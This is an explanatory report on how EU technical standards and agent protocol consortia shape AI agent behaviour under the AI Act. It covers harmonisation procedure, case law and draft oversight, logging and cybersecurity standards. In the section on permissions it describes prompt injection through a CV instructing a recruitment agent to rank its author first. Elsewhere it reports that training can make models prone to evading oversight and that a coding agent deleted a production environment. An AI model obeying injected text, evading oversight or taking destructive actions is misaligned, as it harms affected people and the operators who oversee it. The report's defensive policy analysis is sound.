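# Industry-written technical standards as regulators of AI agent behaviour

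## Standards, EU product law and AI agents: the background

A technical standard is a published document that sets agreed requirements, tests or formats for a product, process or service. In the European Union, the legislature sets general safety goals for products, and private standards bodies write much of the detail that manufacturers follow to meet them. The EU's 2024 AI Act applies this method to AI systems, including AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement.

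The method leaves open who decides what an agent's maker has to build. Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them "effectively". It lists some things an overseer must be able to do, such as stopping the system, but it does not define when oversight is good enough. For example, it does not set how many of an agent's actions a person should approve in advance, or how quickly a stop command must take effect. The committee that drafts European standards under the Act could decide these things, as could the companies that write the protocols through which agents reach tools, data and one another. No legislature asked for those protocols, but they shape the everyday behaviour of agents.

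### Formal standards bodies and protocol consortia

Formal standards bodies are recognised organisations that work through national members or public procedures. ISO and its electrical counterpart IEC operate worldwide. EU law recognises three European bodies: CEN for most products, CENELEC for electrical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC work through national representation, while companies and other organisations participate directly in ETSI, according to the European Parliament's summary of the 2012 regulation on standardisation.

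An engineer who wants to help write a CEN standard first applies to join a national standards body. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) explains that anyone may apply, that the expert's employer pays the membership fee, and that the expert can then ask for a place in a European or international working group. For AI, the relevant group is JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its drafts normally go out to public enquiry before adoption. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost 33% of CEN publications originate in ISO and 73% of CENELEC publications originate in IEC.

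A protocol consortium is a membership group, mostly of companies, that maintains a shared technical specification outside these bodies. Companies join directly on terms the group sets, and its charter determines who may change the specification. The main specifications for agents are MCP, which connects an agent to tools and data, and A2A, which connects agents to one another.

Both kinds of organisation are private, but CEN and CENELEC answer to national members and must consult the public. The Commission can also ask them, through a decision called a standardisation request, to write particular standards in support of a law. A consortium receives no such requests and has no duty to consult anyone outside its membership, so it can publish a new version of a standard as soon as its members agree.

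### The New Approach

Before the European Community left technical detail to standards bodies, it wrote that detail into its product laws, a method lawyers now call the Old Approach. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a summary of the Commission's handbook on product law by the Slovenian certification body SIQ, describes these laws as "detailed texts containing all the necessary technical and administrative requirements". Ministers had to agree unanimously on every specification. Meanwhile each country kept its own safety rules, so a machine that was legal in one member state could be barred from sale in another. Paul Channon, a British trade minister, told Parliament in March 1985 that technical harmonisation had proved "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 March 1985 vol 76 cc220-1W*, 1985).

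The *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) stressed the urgent need to deal with technical barriers to trade. In it, ministers of the European Communities agreed to limit future product laws to essential requirements, meaning the general, legally binding goals that a product must meet, and to leave the technical detail to European standards. Lawmakers were to state those requirements in terms of performance or function where possible, according to *Standards & Legislation in Europe*, a guide from the European standardisation project SESEC. In June 1985 the European Commission set a target of a single market by 1992, with a timetable of more than 300 measures, according to its *Completing the Internal Market* (1989). Ministers could hardly have negotiated the technical details of every product on that schedule.

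Toys show how EU law and technical standards divide the work. They are among the goods that carry the CE mark, according to the British accountancy body ICAEW (2022). EU toy law requires that the detachable parts of a toy for children under three be too large to swallow or inhale, but it gives no dimensions. The European standard EN 71-1 provides a test in which a laboratory places the part in a small cylinder, roughly the size of a young child's throat. The part fails if it fits entirely inside. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a toy built to it meets the requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but must then send the toy to a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such checks.

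In 2008 the EU extended the method under a new name, the New Legislative Framework. The reform kept the division between essential requirements and standards. It strengthened the surrounding system with accreditation for the bodies that test products, common rules for the national authorities that police the market, general principles for the CE mark, and model clauses for legislators to copy into later product laws.

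The AI Act follows that model. A provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, declare that the system complies and affix the CE mark. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, among them risk management, logging, cybersecurity and human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, reports that the two bodies had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

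Gornet and Maxwell describe the AI Act as the first attempt to bring fundamental rights into a product safety scheme, and they doubt that the scheme can work for rights as it does for toys. A manufacturer can measure whether a toy part fits a test cylinder, but whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends on context and, in their view, ultimately needs a judge to decide.

### What an AI agent is

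The Act does not define an agent, so most writers define one by what it does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five functions. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools (such as databases, browsers or payment systems), carries out intermediate steps without asking for approval of each one, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. An agent that handles customer complaints might look up an order, judge that the customer is owed money, issue the refund, and try another payment route if the first one fails. A chatbot that only drafts an apology does none of this. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

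Nannini and colleagues also report that companies are deploying agents at scale, for work including customer service, recruitment, clinical decision support and the management of critical infrastructure. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers such cases.

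### Where agents fall under the AI Act

The Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, European Commission staff take the view that the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them, though the page describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The phrase "Agentic AI" entered the Act in 2026, in a new annex of codes that specify which technologies a notified body is competent to assess. The annex gives it as an example of "other emerging AI technologies" and creates no duties for the makers of agents. Those duties come from three other parts of the Act, and a single agent can fall under all three.

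The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. AAIF, the consortium that hosts MCP, tells developers that few duties may apply to an agent that summarises internal documents, for example, but that connecting it to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants creates a different use case.

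A product that can do almost anything is hard to classify by its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the rest of the marketing promotes such uses. A provider also could not avoid the classification by splitting the work among several agents, because the draft calls for assessing complex and agentic systems as a whole, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. On this reading, many general-purpose agents would count as high-risk unless their providers narrowed what they offer. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version would not bind the courts.

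Transparency duties apply to a much wider range of systems. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. They go beyond the article's wording by adding that an agent should disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. A provider that cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely. The duty does not cover calls between machines whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. These guidelines are final but, like the draft on high-risk systems, non-binding.

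The remaining rules concern the general-purpose model inside the agent. As Nannini and colleagues explain, an agent that runs on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, and often two companies with different duties. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and the Commission's staff count autonomy and tool use among the factors that can decide whether a model is classed this way. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the AI Office supervises agents whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most other agents.

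The same regulation moved several of the Act's dates, partly because the standards were late. The current timetable is as follows.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026; for the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
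| High-risk systems by use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

A high-risk system that reaches the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers often replace the models inside their agents, so whether an older high-risk agent must comply will largely depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

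### Three senses of "real regulator"

Gornet and Maxwell note that some experts expect the real rule-making under the AI Act to happen in standardisation. People make similar claims about the companies behind agent protocols. Such claims can mean at least three things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

One meaning of "regulate" is to have legal effect, so that complying with a rule or departing from it changes a company's legal position. A harmonised standard, which a European body drafts at the Commission's request, has this effect once it has been cited, because an authority that doubts a product made to the standard must then prove that the product does not meet the legal requirements. The codes of practice that the Commission has promoted for general-purpose models do not give companies that advantage. An agent protocol has no legal effect of its own, though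 two companies can write it into a contract.

A rule is compulsory in practice when a company could lawfully ignore it but would lose too much by doing so. Gornet and Maxwell argue that harmonised standards, though formally voluntary, are close to obligatory for firms that want to stay competitive, because proving compliance another way takes more time and money. This can happen without a statute. If most agents reach outside services through one protocol, a software company that does not support it loses those agents' business.

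The last meaning is control over what the technology can do. The toy standard has legal effect and probably compels most manufacturers, but it does not give this kind of control, because a factory can still make a doll with loose eyes and someone has to catch the defect. A protocol can limit what the technology does. If a message format for agents has no field for the person on whose behalf an agent acts, two agents from different makers have no shared way to pass that information on, even if their makers want to. The disclosure that the Commission wants then becomes hard to deliver at the end of a long chain of agents. The control is incomplete, because developers can bypass the protocol or add private extensions, although an extension helps only if the receiving software can read it.

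## How a private document gains legal force

A harmonised standard starts out as a text that no company has to follow. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which the Commission proposed to reform in October 2026, defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". The regulation also sets out how the Commission can give a standard legal effect. Several bodies act in turn, and most can stop the process, but none controls all of it.

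EN 18286, a quality management standard, was the first to complete this process for the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the standard gives providers a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. The maker of a recruitment agent, for example, needs written procedures for testing the agent, managing changes to it and reporting serious incidents.

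### The request

The Commission begins by drafting a standardisation request, in which it sets a deadline and states what the standard must cover. It must consult the European standards bodies and the EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. A committee of national governments then votes on the draft and can block it.

CEN and CENELEC have one month to accept or refuse a request from the Commission, which cannot force them to accept. Since a 2022 amendment, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request and whether to adopt the resulting standard. The change matters most at ETSI, where a company can still help draft a standard the Commission has requested but cannot vote on whether to adopt it.

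The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, while Parliament and the national governments were still negotiating the Act. JTC 21 therefore began drafting standards to fit a bill whose wording was still changing. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one based on the final law.

### Drafting

JTC 21's experts write the text. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was examining the openness of this work, the European Commission reported that seven of its officials had registered as observers in the committee. They attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but do not vote or write. The Commission regards technical content as a matter for the standards bodies and says it has no power to interfere as long as those bodies follow EU procedure and the text matches the legal requirements.

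In practice the Commission has a good deal of influence, because the experts know it will later decide whether their standard gains legal effect. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail.

The Commission also ruled out having the European bodies adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, unchanged. It judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it defines risk differently from the Act. ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well while its recruitment agent turned away qualified applicants.

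While a European standard is in preparation, national standards bodies may not publish new national standards that conflict with it. Once it is published, they must withdraw any existing ones that do.

### Public enquiry and vote

The committee sends its complete draft out to public enquiry, where anyone with an interest can comment. The national bodies then vote and can reject the draft, but they cannot lower what the Act requires. If they approved a standard that fell short of Article 17, the Commission could decline to cite it.

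CEN and CENELEC normally hold a second vote on the text revised after the enquiry. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, they decided in October 2025 to speed up the AI standards by allowing direct publication after a favourable enquiry vote. This gives the national bodies one fewer chance to reject a text. In *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, the business journalist Prickett dates the announcement to 30 October. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened the same day, according to Longterm Wiki. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

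### Assessment and citation

EN 18286 then had no legal effect for three months. Citation was still only expected when the standards bodies announced their approval in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A provider that adopted the standard in August gained a management system but no presumption of conformity.

During this period the Commission checks the standard against its request and against the law. In some fields it hires outside consultants, but for AI it decided to rely on its own staff, who use the consultants' checklist. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should avoid interpreting the law. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard fits that last criterion badly, because Article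 17 regulates how the company works.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, or cite it with a restriction that excludes part of it. It cannot rewrite a clause itself, so it has to ask CEN and CENELEC to revise it. But if a standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the regulation obliges the Commission to publish the reference "without delay". If the standards prove inadequate, the Commission can consider adopting common specifications of its own.

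The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, effective 14 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the first request. A citation identifies a standard but does not reproduce its text, which remains with CEN and CENELEC. Their national members sell copies.

### Formal objections

A member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard does not fully satisfy the law it supports, and must explain its reasons in detail. The European Commission then consults the committee of national governments for that law, if there is one, and decides. It can refuse to cite a standard it has not yet cited, or cite it with a restriction. It can also keep, restrict or withdraw an existing citation. The Commission announces its decisions on its *Notification system* web page.

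Before a standard is cited, the governments' opinion is only advisory, but afterwards they vote under a procedure that lets them block the Commission's proposed decision. Companies, trade unions and campaign groups cannot lodge a formal objection themselves, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

### What the courts have decided

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has had to determine what kind of rule this process produces. An early case, *Fra.bo* (2012), concerned a private German standard for copper pipe fittings. DVGW, an association for the gas and water industry, cancelled an Italian manufacturer's certificate because the company had not supplied results from a new 3,000-hour test. German law presumed that fittings with a DVGW certificate were compliant. DVGW argued that EU rules on the free movement of goods did not bind a private association.

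The Court held that those rules do apply to a private body's standards and certificates if national law treats its certificates as proof of compliance and this restricts sales of uncertified products. It noted that only DVGW could issue the certificate, that the alternative, an individual expert report, was of little practical use, and that almost all German customers bought certified fittings. Gornet and Maxwell read the case as showing that harmonised standards can be mandatory in practice. The case supports that view only by analogy, because no harmonised standard covered the fittings.

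*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a harmonised European standard. A builder had bought rock aggregate for a building in Dublin under a contract that required the aggregate to meet the Irish version of the standard. The building later cracked, and the builder blamed pyrite in the rock. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, given that a private body had written it.

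The judges answered that they could, because a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". They already had jurisdiction over measures that outside bodies adopt to implement EU law, even non-binding ones. They reasoned that a harmonised standard is such a measure because it puts the law's essential requirements into technical form, and products that meet it gain access to the whole EU market. It has that effect even though there are other ways to prove compliance. The judges also stressed that the process is under public control, since the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and the standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes the reference.

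The EU Court of Justice cited its own 2014 ruling against Germany for demanding more of construction products than the harmonised standards did. If the same reasoning holds under the AI Act, a government that finds EN 18286 too weak could not add its own requirements for quality management and would have to lodge a formal objection instead.

Lawyers disagree about how far *James Elliott* reaches. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues that the ruling's description of harmonised standards as part of EU law concerns only the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, expects the ruling to involve European judges more in technical standardisation.

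The Court's next major ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), favours the broader reading. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It reasoned that people must be able to read the law, that cited standards are part of it, and that people may need the text to check whether a product complies. The public interest in disclosure therefore outweighed the commercial interest. The Court relied on *James Elliott* even though the dispute was about access to documents, not the Court's own jurisdiction.

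The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards, as CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024) notes in its headline. National bodies can still sell a text that the Commission must disclose on request. The Commission interprets the duty to disclose as starting only when a standard is cited. On that view, the ruling gave the public no right to see drafts of EN 18286 or the minutes of the meetings that shaped it, although the public could comment during the enquiry.

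### What the presumption covers

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. If a cited standard covers only cybersecurity, a provider that follows it still has to show by other means that people can oversee its agent. A provider can also follow part of a standard and gain the presumption for that part alone.

The wording of the Act also leaves doubt about whether following EN 18286 creates a presumption for Article 17. In the *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*, the Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which deal with matters such as risk management and human oversight, and not Article 17. The European Parliament and Council's July 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for providers' obligations, which include Article 17, but only in a passage on standards that the Commission must request in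 future. The Commission implied that the presumption extends to Article 17 when it cited EN 18286. If an authority contested this, a court would have to decide whether the Act supports it.

Even a secure presumption of conformity does not rule out claims under other laws. In *James Elliott* the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the presumption exists to let products circulate freely, and does not oblige a national court to find that goods are of merchantable quality or fit for their purpose under a sales contract. A bank that buys a faulty credit-scoring agent could therefore sue the seller even if the agent met every cited standard. Data protection and discrimination law also continue to apply.

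According to *Public.Resource.Org*, an authority can rebut the presumption by showing that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard itself is deficient. A product might fail to meet the standard, for instance, because the provider's records describe tests that its staff never ran. Proving a deficiency is harder, and it affects every company that relies on the standard. Under the AI Act, if a national authority restricts a system and the Commission traces the problem to a gap in a standard, the Commission must open the same procedure that follows a formal objection.

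Under Article 82 of the Act, if a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to deal with the risk, even if the system complies with the Act.

### When a provider may assess itself

Standards can also determine who checks a system before sale. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 43* sets out the rules, together with the changes made in July 2026. Where the Commission has adopted common specifications, these can replace harmonised standards.

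| High-risk system | Provider applies harmonised standards for all the requirements | Provider does not |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Provider chooses between self-assessment and a notified body | Notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys (Annex I, Section A) | Procedure in the product law, including self-assessment where that law allows it | Procedure in the product law, but without any self-assessment option that depends on standards |

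Most agents that count as high-risk because of their use would fall in the middle row. Their providers assess their own compliance, whether or not they follow a standard, and no outsider has to approve the result before sale. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. The Commission can later extend notified-body assessment to these uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

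For biometric systems, the standards affect which procedure a provider must follow. EN 18286 alone is not enough, because Article 43 requires standards that cover the technical requirements for the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 supports Article 17. Unless suitable standards or common specifications are available by December 2027, providers of new biometric systems will need a notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority takes that role.

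Regulated products raise a similar problem. A toy maker that follows the toy standards can normally assess its own toy without a notified body. If the toy contains a high-risk AI system, the maker can do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's technical requirements. The July 2026 amendment confirmed that a high-risk AI component does not in itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. It also requires the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the Act and product law together.

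### Voluntary in law, compulsory in practice?

Gornet and Maxwell argue that companies can hardly avoid harmonised standards, and the Court of Justice came close to this view in *Public.Resource.Org*. Drawing on *Fra.bo*, it observed that administrative difficulties and extra costs may rule out alternatives such as an expert report. How far this holds under the AI Act depends on the AI system.

A company that does not follow a cited standard has to make its own case for compliance. Annex IV of the Act requires the company's technical documentation to describe in detail the solutions it has adopted to meet the requirements. If the Commission cited a standard on human oversight, the maker of a recruitment agent could follow it and point to the relevant clauses. A competitor that did not follow it would have to argue from the general wording of Article 14 that its own arrangement, such as having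 a recruiter approve every rejection, was effective. If an authority disagreed, the competitor would have no presumption of conformity to rely on.

Departing from the standards need not be prohibitive for the maker of a recruitment agent. It pays no notified body either way, so the added burden is mainly engineers' and lawyers' time and the risk of having misjudged the law. A large developer with its own compliance staff might accept that to keep its own methods. The provider of a biometric system has a much stronger reason to follow the standards, because departing from them means an outside assessment.

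When the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, they warned that delays to standards and other guidance risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". This is good evidence that they did not expect most companies to manage easily without standards, though they also gave the late appointment of national authorities as a reason.

Customers can also make a standard binding by contract. A bank or public agency that buys agents may write EN 18286 into its purchasing terms, much as the builder in *James Elliott* did with the standard for aggregate. The supplier would then have to follow the standard, even if the Act let it choose another method.

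## What the AI Act standards require of agents

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work and gives little guidance on what an agent must be able to do or be prevented from doing. That guidance will have to come from the other standards JTC 21 is writing, which support the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Those standards are all still drafts.

### The drafts and who can read them

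JTC 21 reorganised its "trustworthiness framework" during 2026. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. The draft that went out to enquiry in May as CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers only logging. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists transparency and human oversight as separate parts. Accuracy has moved to a fourth part, whose scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, does not mention robustness.

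Drafts stay confidential until their public enquiry. According to Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, outsiders had to piece together what they could from meeting minutes and draft work programmes until the first enquiries opened. Each national body runs its own enquiry, so the dates differ by country. The German standards body, DIN, lists the human oversight draft in its catalogue from €105.20, with comments due by 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its risk management draft is priced from €173.40, with comments due by 11 November (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The British body, BSI, lets people read and comment on the oversight draft on its website.

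In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Standard | AI Act article | Latest status | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | German enquiry closed 11 November 2026 | Public draft |
| Data quality and governance (prEN 18284) | 10 | DIN still listed it as a project in August 2026 | Confidential draft |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | 10 | DIN dates its draft edition to November 2026 | Public draft |
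| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | 12 | CEN submitted it to enquiry on 28 May 2026 | Public draft |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) | 13 | DIN dates its draft edition to January 2027 | Confidential until enquiry |
| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | 14 | German enquiry closed 7 October 2026 | Public draft |
| Accuracy (prEN 18229-4) | 15 | DIN opened its project in August 2026 | Confidential draft |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | CEN-CENELEC submitted it to enquiry in May 2026 | Public draft |
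| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Cited in October 2026 | Published and on sale |

A provider cannot apply most of these documents in isolation. The logging draft, for example, relies on the standards for quality management and risk management and on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logs. Some cross-references have not been updated since the reorganisation. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), still cites Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework by its old title and treats it as covering transparency and oversight, which it no longer does. JTC 21 can correct this after the enquiry, when texts often change substantially. ETUC reported that EN 18286 drew 1,288 comments at the enquiry stage and did not win enough national votes at the first attempt.

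### Why the standards do not define an agent

Neither the Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a legal category. Nannini and colleagues say lawmakers chose this deliberately so that the definition of AI systems would not need updating whenever engineers changed the architecture. The definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", from programs that ask permission at every step to those that never ask.

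The case for this approach is that risk depends mostly on use, and the Act already classifies most systems by use. Vendors could also design around a legal definition. If the law defined agents by their lack of human approval, a vendor could add one token approval step and argue that its product no longer qualified. There is also no agreed definition to borrow, although ISO and IEC are revising their AI terminology standard, partly to address agents.

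*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that neutral wording can still carry assumptions about the technology its drafters knew. The Act's accuracy requirement assumes that an output is either right or wrong, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single answer is correct. The Act also lists attacks that providers must guard against, such as data poisoning, but does not mention prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document redirect the agent that reads it. Gardhouse and Oueslati, who work at the think tank The Future Society, want the Commission to make sure that JTC 21 addresses agents explicitly.

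Their examples support agent-specific standards more strongly than an agent-specific law. A committee can add a clause about tool use to a standard without changing which products the Act covers. JTC 21 seems to have begun doing so. According to Nannini and colleagues, the cybersecurity draft identifies open-ended code execution as a risk and uses an email agent as an example.

Their account of the drafts calls for some caution, however. They worked from the January 2026 versions, most of which were confidential, so they often infer from the Act what a standard would have to contain instead of reporting the standard's clauses. At least one of them also has a stake in the standards, since StandICT.eu lists Enrico Panai as a convenor for the accuracy standard.

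### Permissions outside the model

Suppose an employer buys an agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews through the company calendar and emails rejections. Because its purpose is recruitment, the Act classes it as high-risk, and its provider must meet all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

Article 15 requires the agent to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use or performance. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in their CV telling the agent to rank them first. The provider could instruct the model to ignore such text, but Nannini and colleagues argue that this instruction is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. They want the software around the model to enforce the limits. An agent that summarises emails should have a connection that can read the inbox but not send or delete anything.

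In recruitment, this means the agent could read applications for open vacancies and write to interviewers' calendars, but could not open payroll records or delete an application. It also should not be able to do anything the recruiter using it is not allowed to do. A standard could require separate permissions for each type of action, and credentials that the agent holds only while it performs that action. It could also require the agent's permissions to be reduced once it has read material from an outsider, and logs that distinguish the recruiter's orders from the agent's own decisions. A tester can check much of this by attempting a forbidden action and seeing whether the software blocks it.

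Permissions help much less when the agent must be able to take the harmful action. The recruitment agent must be able to send rejections, so someone who manipulates it could have a strong candidate rejected without breaching any permission. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and others, which found that existing defences do not prevent this kind of misuse or stop an attack from spreading from one tool to the next. A tester can count how many known attacks succeed, but that count is a poor guide to how the agent will handle attacks nobody has tried yet. ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on AI cybersecurity, covers prompt injection but contains no testable requirements.

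Spain's data protection authority suggested a simpler rule in February 2026. According to a summary by Smith, one of Nannini's co-authors, an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action that affects people, all at the same time. The recruitment agent does all three when it reads strangers' CVs, handles personal records and decides whom to reject, so a person would probably need to oversee the rejections. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, but it would also cover many agents that do no harm.

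### Oversight of fast or irreversible actions

Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand, monitor and interrupt it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Nannini and colleagues point out that, because of this qualification, the Act does not require human approval before every action. The provider of the recruitment agent has to work out which actions need approval.

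A recruiter can redo a ranking or cancel an interview, but a rejection is harder to undo because the applicant may have accepted another job by the time anyone notices the mistake. Nannini and colleagues consider later review insufficient where an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk. They call for confirmation before the action, undo functions where possible, and limits on autonomy that the customer can adjust. To keep approvals from stalling other work, they would suspend only the steps that depend on the pending decision, so the agent could keep booking interviews while a recruiter checked the rejections. They also warn that training can make a model prone to evading oversight, which is another reason to place the controls outside the model.

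Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that Article 14 wrongly treats stopping an agent as straightforward. An agent can act faster than a person can respond, and once it has placed an order or made a payment there may be no safe state to return to. They cite a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, causing a 13-hour regional outage that a stop button would have done little to prevent once the deletion had gone through.

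The human oversight draft addresses this problem. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on the time available to react, on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on overload. The draft distinguishes retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also separates four functions: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and moving the system to a safe state.

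Providers will probably still set the numerical limits themselves. The clause on reaction time is in the draft's risk management part, which suggests that each provider will derive a time limit from its own risk analysis. The risk management draft similarly requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could therefore follow the standard while tolerating very different rates of wrongful rejection.

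A standard for every sector could hardly set a single figure, since a rejection email can wait until morning while an agent that helps run a power grid may have to act within seconds. But this means the Act largely leaves the meaning of "effective" oversight to the standard, and the standard leaves much of the decision to the company it regulates. An authority could still challenge a provider's criteria, but the standard would contain no figure to compare them with.

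It is also hard to measure whether human review works. A recruiter who has to review 300 rejections in an afternoon may approve them all. The oversight draft has a clause on testing for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. A provider could plant known errors among the rejections and count how many the recruiter catches. That would show only how one group of recruiters performed under one workload, and a customer with fewer staff might do far worse. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures that nobody could realistically have prevented.

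If a provider has identified a harm that is irreversible, the logging draft requires it to keep the logs long enough for someone to detect the harm and trace its cause. For a recruitment agent this could be a long time, because a rejected applicant may come to suspect discrimination only months later, perhaps on hearing who got the job.

### Telling the people an agent affects

The employer and the recruiter know they are using an agent, but the applicants may not know they are dealing with one. The Commission reads the disclosure duty in Article 50 as covering the emails the agent sends them. If an employer uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people, Article 26 separately requires the employer to tell them.

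Nannini and colleagues read the transparency duties more broadly, as covering everyone whose rights or interests an agent affects. Their examples include a person whose account an agent changes through another company's software. The wording of Article 50 gives good support for informing someone who receives an agent's email, but much less for informing the account holder, because the agent never interacts with them directly.

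The JTC 21 standards will not resolve this. In the *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*, the Commission asks for specifications of Articles 9 to 15 and 17, but not Article 50. The transparency standard supports Article 13, which requires the provider to give its customer enough information to interpret the system's output and use it properly. An employer could receive excellent documentation while its applicants did not know that software had rejected them.

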